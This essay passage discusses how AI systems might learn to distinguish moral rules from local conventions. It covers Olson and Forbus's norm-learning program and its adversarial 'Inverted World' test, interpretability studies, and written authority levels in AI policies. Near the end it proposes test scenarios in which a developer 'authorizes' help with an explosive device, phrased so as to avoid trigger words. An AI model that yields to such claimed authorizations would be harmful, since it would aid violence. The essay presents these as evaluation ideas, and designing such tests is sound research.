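Some mistakes affect everyone at once. The Mongolian students, for example, may have taken the authority's view as mere opinion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the villagers misunderstand the observer's question in this way and will say "no" whatever they think. Even if they otherwise answer perfectly, a thousand "no" answers favor the moral hypothesis by only 10 to 1, the same as a single "no".

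The observer could check for this kind of mistake by asking a control question about something that is clearly a convention, such as holding the village market on Tuesdays. If residents say that a Wednesday market would be wrong even after the council had moved it, the observer should reword the question.

People may also answer strategically. A resident who is tired of sweeping up mud might tell the robot that the rule about shoes holds everywhere. Others may answer sincerely but wrongly, because they have never lived without the rule and cannot predict how they would feel if it were dropped.

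### Divided answers

Suppose seven of ten residents say wearing shoes indoors would be wrong even with permission, and three say it would be fine. A learner that assumes the whole village shares one view will treat the three answers as mistakes. They cancel three of the seven "wrong" answers, and the remaining four favor the moral hypothesis by 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1.

But the residents may simply disagree. If a share m of them hold the rule as moral, and each answer is still 90% reliable, the expected proportion of "no" answers is

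0.9m + 0.1(1 − m).

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives m = 0.75. A robot about to visit a householder it has not met should therefore put the probability that he holds the rule as moral at about 75%. If he then says that he would not mind, his answer outweighs what the robot learned from polling his neighbors, and the odds fall from 3 to 1 in favor to 3 to 1 against. At that probability, 25%, the robot should be indifferent between keeping and dropping the rule about shoes.

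### Learning norms from testimony

People also state rules without waiting for a question. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a program that learns from English sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus." It turns each sentence into a norm frame, a record with four slots:

- **Behavior:** eating.
- **Context:** on a bus.
- **Evaluation:** whether the behavior is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The program can also record a less specific verdict, such as "optional or impermissible."
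- **Prevalence:** how often people do it, from "never" to "continuously."

The program stores how people judge an action separately from how common the action is, because the two can differ. Cheating, for instance, is common, although most people condemn it. A learner that kept the two separate would also not mistake the villagers' porridge for an obligation, since it could record that they eat porridge continuously and that eating it is optional.

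The program combines statements from several people using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that lets a learner leave some belief uncommitted. Olson and Forbus give the example of a child on his first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells must be either obligatory or optional, but the child can't tell which. The theory lets him assign belief to "obligatory or optional" without dividing it between the two.

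The theory gives each possible verdict two scores. Belief is the weight of evidence that specifically supports the verdict, and plausibility is the weight of evidence that does not contradict it. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) describes a later version of the program, in which the learner accepts a verdict if the average of the two scores is at least 0.9.

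A short calculation shows what this rule does with disagreement. Suppose each statement carries a weight of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 stays uncommitted.

| Testimony about indoor shoes | Belief in "impermissible" | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident says "impermissible" | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A second says "optional" | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A third says "impermissible" | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

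With these weights, a majority of one is always enough for the program to accept a rule. If 51 residents said "impermissible" and 50 said "optional," the average would be about 0.91, and the program would accept the prohibition. It treats the residents' answers as measurements of a single quantity, so it doesn't distinguish a divided village from one with a firm rule. A narrow majority could also lead it to accept that hitting people is obligatory.

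### Moral axioms

In the 2023 paper, Olson and Forbus add principles that testimony cannot overturn. The program works as follows.

1. The designers write a few moral axioms as norm frames. Four prohibit harming an agent, being unfair, restricting someone's freedom and blocking access to resources. A fifth requires helping. The context slot is empty, which means that the axiom applies everywhere.
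2. The program has a large database of everyday facts, including that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it.
3. When someone asks about kicking a dog, the program sets up an imaginary scene with a kicker and a dog. It then checks whether the facts of that scene imply the behavior in any axiom.
4. Here they imply harming an agent, so the program concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible and stores this conclusion as knowledge.
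5. If the program has knowledge about an act, it adopts that verdict. Otherwise, it adopts whatever verdict it has learned from testimony.

Because of the last step, the program will still condemn kicking a dog however many people tell it that doing so is good. In the earlier notation, an axiom with an empty context slot has a cost of λf, without g. The designers have therefore decided, before the program receives any testimony, that rules derived from the axioms do not depend on local backing. All other rules can vary with what people say.

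### The Inverted World

Olson and Forbus tested the program on descriptions of transgressions from several studies that had used questions like Turiel's. Removing duplicates left 34 moral cases and 75 conventional ones. They then reversed every evaluation in the training data to build what they call the Inverted World, where people say that hitting others, talking back to a teacher and eating with one's fingers are obligatory.

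The reversal takes the place of Turiel's authority question, which asks whether hitting would be OK if an authority permitted it. The researchers gave the program testimony in favor of hitting and then asked it whether hitting was OK. They compared the full program with a version that had no axioms.

| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral cases judged correctly** | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
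| **Inverted conventions adopted** | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The score of zero was predictable, because a program without axioms accepts whatever it is told. The 74 adopted conventions are more informative, because a program that rejected all testimony could also do well on the moral cases but would fail to learn local customs. With its axioms, this program would not hit anyone in the Inverted World but would still drink soup straight from the bowl, as people there do.

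The program rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, because its database linked talking back to harm. If talking back hurts a teacher mainly because schools expect deference, that harm is contingent and should disappear in a world where pupils are supposed to talk back. The program checks for harm without first reversing the convention, so it can treat contingent harm as intrinsic.

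The program also had to give a reason for each verdict. In 26 of the 28 moral cases it judged correctly, it cited the axiom that Olson and Forbus had chosen. In one of the other two, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a restriction of freedom.

### Why prohibitions worked better than obligations

All 27 moral cases based on prohibitions succeeded, but only 1 of 7 based on the obligation to help did. The difference comes from how general acts relate to specific ones. A broad prohibition covers every specific way of breaking it. If it is wrong to harm anyone, then it is wrong to kick anyone, because every kick of this kind is a harm.

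An obligation does not extend to specific acts in the same way. If people ought to help others, it doesn't follow that a particular person ought to share her lunch, since she could help in some other way. The program can infer only more general obligations, such as an obligation to perform some social action. When people in the Inverted World tell it that nobody should help an injured person, it has not inferred any specific obligation that would lead it to reject their testimony.

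Olson and Forbus compare this to Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which state exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgment about when and how to act. They suggest that designers could write more specific obligations, such as donating once a year, or that the program could reason about what happens when someone fails to act. For example, if leaving an unconscious person in the street causes harm, the prohibition on harm would apply.

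### Who chooses the axioms

A high score in this test shows that the program can connect a described act with the right axiom, but not that the axioms identify the rules people regard as moral. One reason is that Olson and Forbus used the axioms to prepare the answers. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, they changed the label to fit their principles, and they don't report how many labels they changed. They also put every nonmoral category, such as school rules and forms of address, under "conventional," and added concepts that the database lacked.

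Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), presents the same experiment with the same Inverted World figures, so it is not an independent replication. In the Normal World, where the evaluations keep their original direction, the program answered all 109 questions correctly with or without axioms. A tester who saw only these answers could not have told the two versions apart, just as the observer cannot tell a moral rule from a conventional one while both have backing.

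The dissertation also shows how much the designers had to supply. It lists seven axioms instead of the paper's five, adding prohibitions on lying and on breaking agreements. Olson wrote another 120 facts and 20 rules for the database, including a rule that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. He names three problems with axioms written by people: they may be biased, the program can neither produce nor criticize them, and they can be too strict. For example, the ban on harm makes it wrong for a surgeon to cut into a patient during a lifesaving operation.

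Olson and Forbus chose the axioms to say what is right, not to predict what a community thinks. In their view, some societies' moral beliefs are wrong. They say the Hindu rule against eating chicken after a father's funeral should not count as a moral prohibition in their theory, though it could count as a convention. A robot with these axioms would expect a family that follows the rule to change its mind if local practice changed, but the family may believe that no authority could make the meal acceptable.

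Designers could use axioms to limit what a robot may do and use people's answers to predict what will offend them. The robot could then refuse to hit anyone, even where the neighbors recommend it, and avoid serving chicken after a funeral without an axiom forbidding it.

### What language models can learn from text

Large language models learn from text, which contains more than descriptions of behavior. A novel may describe a visitor taking off her shoes, a guidebook may explain that the host can waive the custom, and an essay may argue that nobody has the right to hit a child, even if the law allows it. The identifiability argument assumes that the learner has only demonstrations, so it does not show that a language model must confuse the two kinds of rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses the statements about permission in its training text.

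There is very little direct evidence, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put both of Turiel's questions to a range of current models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for models, lists several ways of measuring their moral views, including questionnaires about moral values and a test based on Kohlberg's theory, but not Turiel's interview. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that evaluations mainly measure whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. A model can match people by calling both hitting and wearing pajamas to school wrong, without showing which verdict it would change if the teacher gave permission.

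Delphi, an older model trained to give moral verdicts, often failed to separate moral violations from odd behavior. In a test reported in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), it called 11 of 16 merely conventional violations wrong. One was a man putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad, which people gave an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people compared a model's evaluations of moral and conventional transgressions with evaluations by humans. They preferred the model's in both cases, and more strongly for moral transgressions. But this measured how good the explanations seemed, and the researchers did not ask the model whether permission would change its verdict.

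### Evidence from inside the models

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined how 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters represent different kinds of norms. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In some pairs the difference was moral, and in others it concerned etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed this check.

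Liga and colleagues then looked for attention heads whose output changed a model's moral verdict. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words into later stages of processing. The same heads accounted for about as large a share of the verdict for other norms as for moral ones. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Removing these heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter for both kinds of norm.

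The models could still identify the kind of norm involved. When asked what a pair was "a matter of," they gave the highest probability to the human raters' category 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little effect on the verdict. In seven of eight models, interfering with the part of the internal state that carried it weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%.

These models therefore have information about a norm's category that a record of compliance would not contain. Liga and colleagues never varied permission, so their experiment does not show whether the models would use this information when an authority lifts a rule. A model could correctly classify taking off one's shoes as etiquette and still treat it as required after the host had said not to bother.

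Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found patterns inside 14 models that correspond to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used conventional violations as a comparison, citing Turiel. They could shift a model's moral answers by strengthening the corresponding pattern. "Authority" here means concern about respect for authority, not whether an authority could make an act acceptable.

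*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closer to the right method because it changes one feature of a scenario, such as the benefits of breaking a rule, the vividness of a victim's suffering or the relationship between the people involved, and compares the verdicts. Adding a version in which someone with authority permits the act would test whether the verdicts depend on authority.

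### How to test a language model

Researchers could test a model directly by presenting the same act in a village that forbids it, in the same village after the council has permitted it, and in a city where everyone accepts it. They would need to invent some of the rules, because the model's training data may include decades of articles about children who hit each other or call teachers by their first names. A model could repeat the standard answers to those examples without being able to classify an unfamiliar rule.

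The wording would also have to vary. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models' scores on the test based on Kohlberg's theory fall considerably when researchers change the language or the prompt. The survey also cites evidence that models adjust their moral justifications to the political identity a prompt suggests. A single question from a speaker who clearly approves of the rule could therefore reveal more about how the model responds to that speaker than about its view of the rule.

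Testing what the model does as well as what it says would be better still. The researchers could ask it to manage visits to a house, tell it partway through that the householder has dropped the rule about shoes, and see whether it keeps reminding guests of it. They could then say that the householder also permits hitting and see whether the model will help a guest plan an assault.

### Written levels of authority

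AI companies have begun to state in writing which of their rules other people may change. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each policy or instruction has a level of authority, and that when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, a model should follow the one with the higher level of authority.

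| Kind of rule | Example | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard rule** | Don't help anyone make a bomb | Neither developers nor users |
| **User-level default** | Be truthful and objective | Developers or users, but only with an explicit instruction |
| **Guideline-level default** | Use a suitable tone and style | Developers or users, even without saying so directly |

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to make fun of him. The model should generally do so, because the policy against abusing users has less authority than his request. A hard rule forbids helping with a bomb, so the user's permission makes no difference. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) applies the same approach to harmful requests. The model should obey users and developers except in specific categories where it must refuse or give a safer answer.

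A learner can read in OpenAI's Model Spec which rules depend on users' permission, instead of inferring this from behavior. But a hard rule is not the same as a moral rule, because even the hard rules depend on the authority of OpenAI, which can revise the document. Some hard rules also depend on place, since they require models to avoid breaking laws, which differ between countries. Truthfulness, which many people regard as a moral duty, is a default that users can change. The levels in the Model Spec show who may change a rule, which is one part of the distinction between moral rules and conventions.

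According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude was a list of principles from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The declaration makes claims about everyone everywhere, while Apple can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. A reader cannot tell from the list alone which principles would still hold without their source.

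The new constitution includes a few hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a biological weapons attack. For most other behavior, Anthropic relies more on explaining why it wants Claude to act in a certain way. It argues that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in unanticipated situations.

Reasons can help a robot decide whether a rule applies in a new place because they indicate what the rule depends on. If a householder tells the robot that shoes scratch his soft wooden floor, it can check the floors in the city. If he says that taking them off is simply the local custom, it can check the city's customs. The request "Please take off your shoes" alone doesn't tell the robot what to check. A stated reason can be incomplete, though. A householder who mentions only the floor may also care about the custom, and may be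 offended if the robot wears its shoes on a stone patio.

### Training on examples of compliance

A company that has written these distinctions into a document still has to train the model to make them. Its training set might contain 10,000 conversations in which the model never insults a user and never helps with a bomb, and in which nobody asks for an insult or claims that bomb-making is allowed. A model that treats both prohibitions as fixed and a model that treats both as defaults would fit these examples perfectly. But the first would refuse to make fun of a user who requested it, and the second would help with the bomb once a developer approved.

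The missing examples are conversations in which someone tries to override a rule. In some, users ask the model to make fun of them and it does. In others, a developer authorizes help with a bomb and the model still refuses. A few of these could be enough to tell the two rules apart, whereas another 10,000 conversations without an attempted override would not help. The Model Spec contains a few short examples of this kind. They often involve hard requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and usually show both a good and a bad response.

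A written document makes such examples easier to produce. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training data, and Fortune says that during training Claude critiques and revises its responses according to the constitution's principles. People or models writing this material can invent a case in which someone with authority permits a dangerous act, while an observer who records only ordinary conversations might wait a long time to see one.

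Even then, the training may not teach the intended distinction. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It might learn, for instance, to refuse whenever it sees the word "bomb" rather than that developers cannot override a hard rule. Liga and colleagues found a similar shortcut. Most of the patterns they examined that seemed to represent moral content responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt.

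Testers can check for this by changing the words and the authority separately. They might have a developer approve a request for an explosive device that doesn't use the word "bomb." They might then ask for a history of bomb disposal without mentioning permission. A model that had learned only to avoid the word would help with the device and refuse to write the history.
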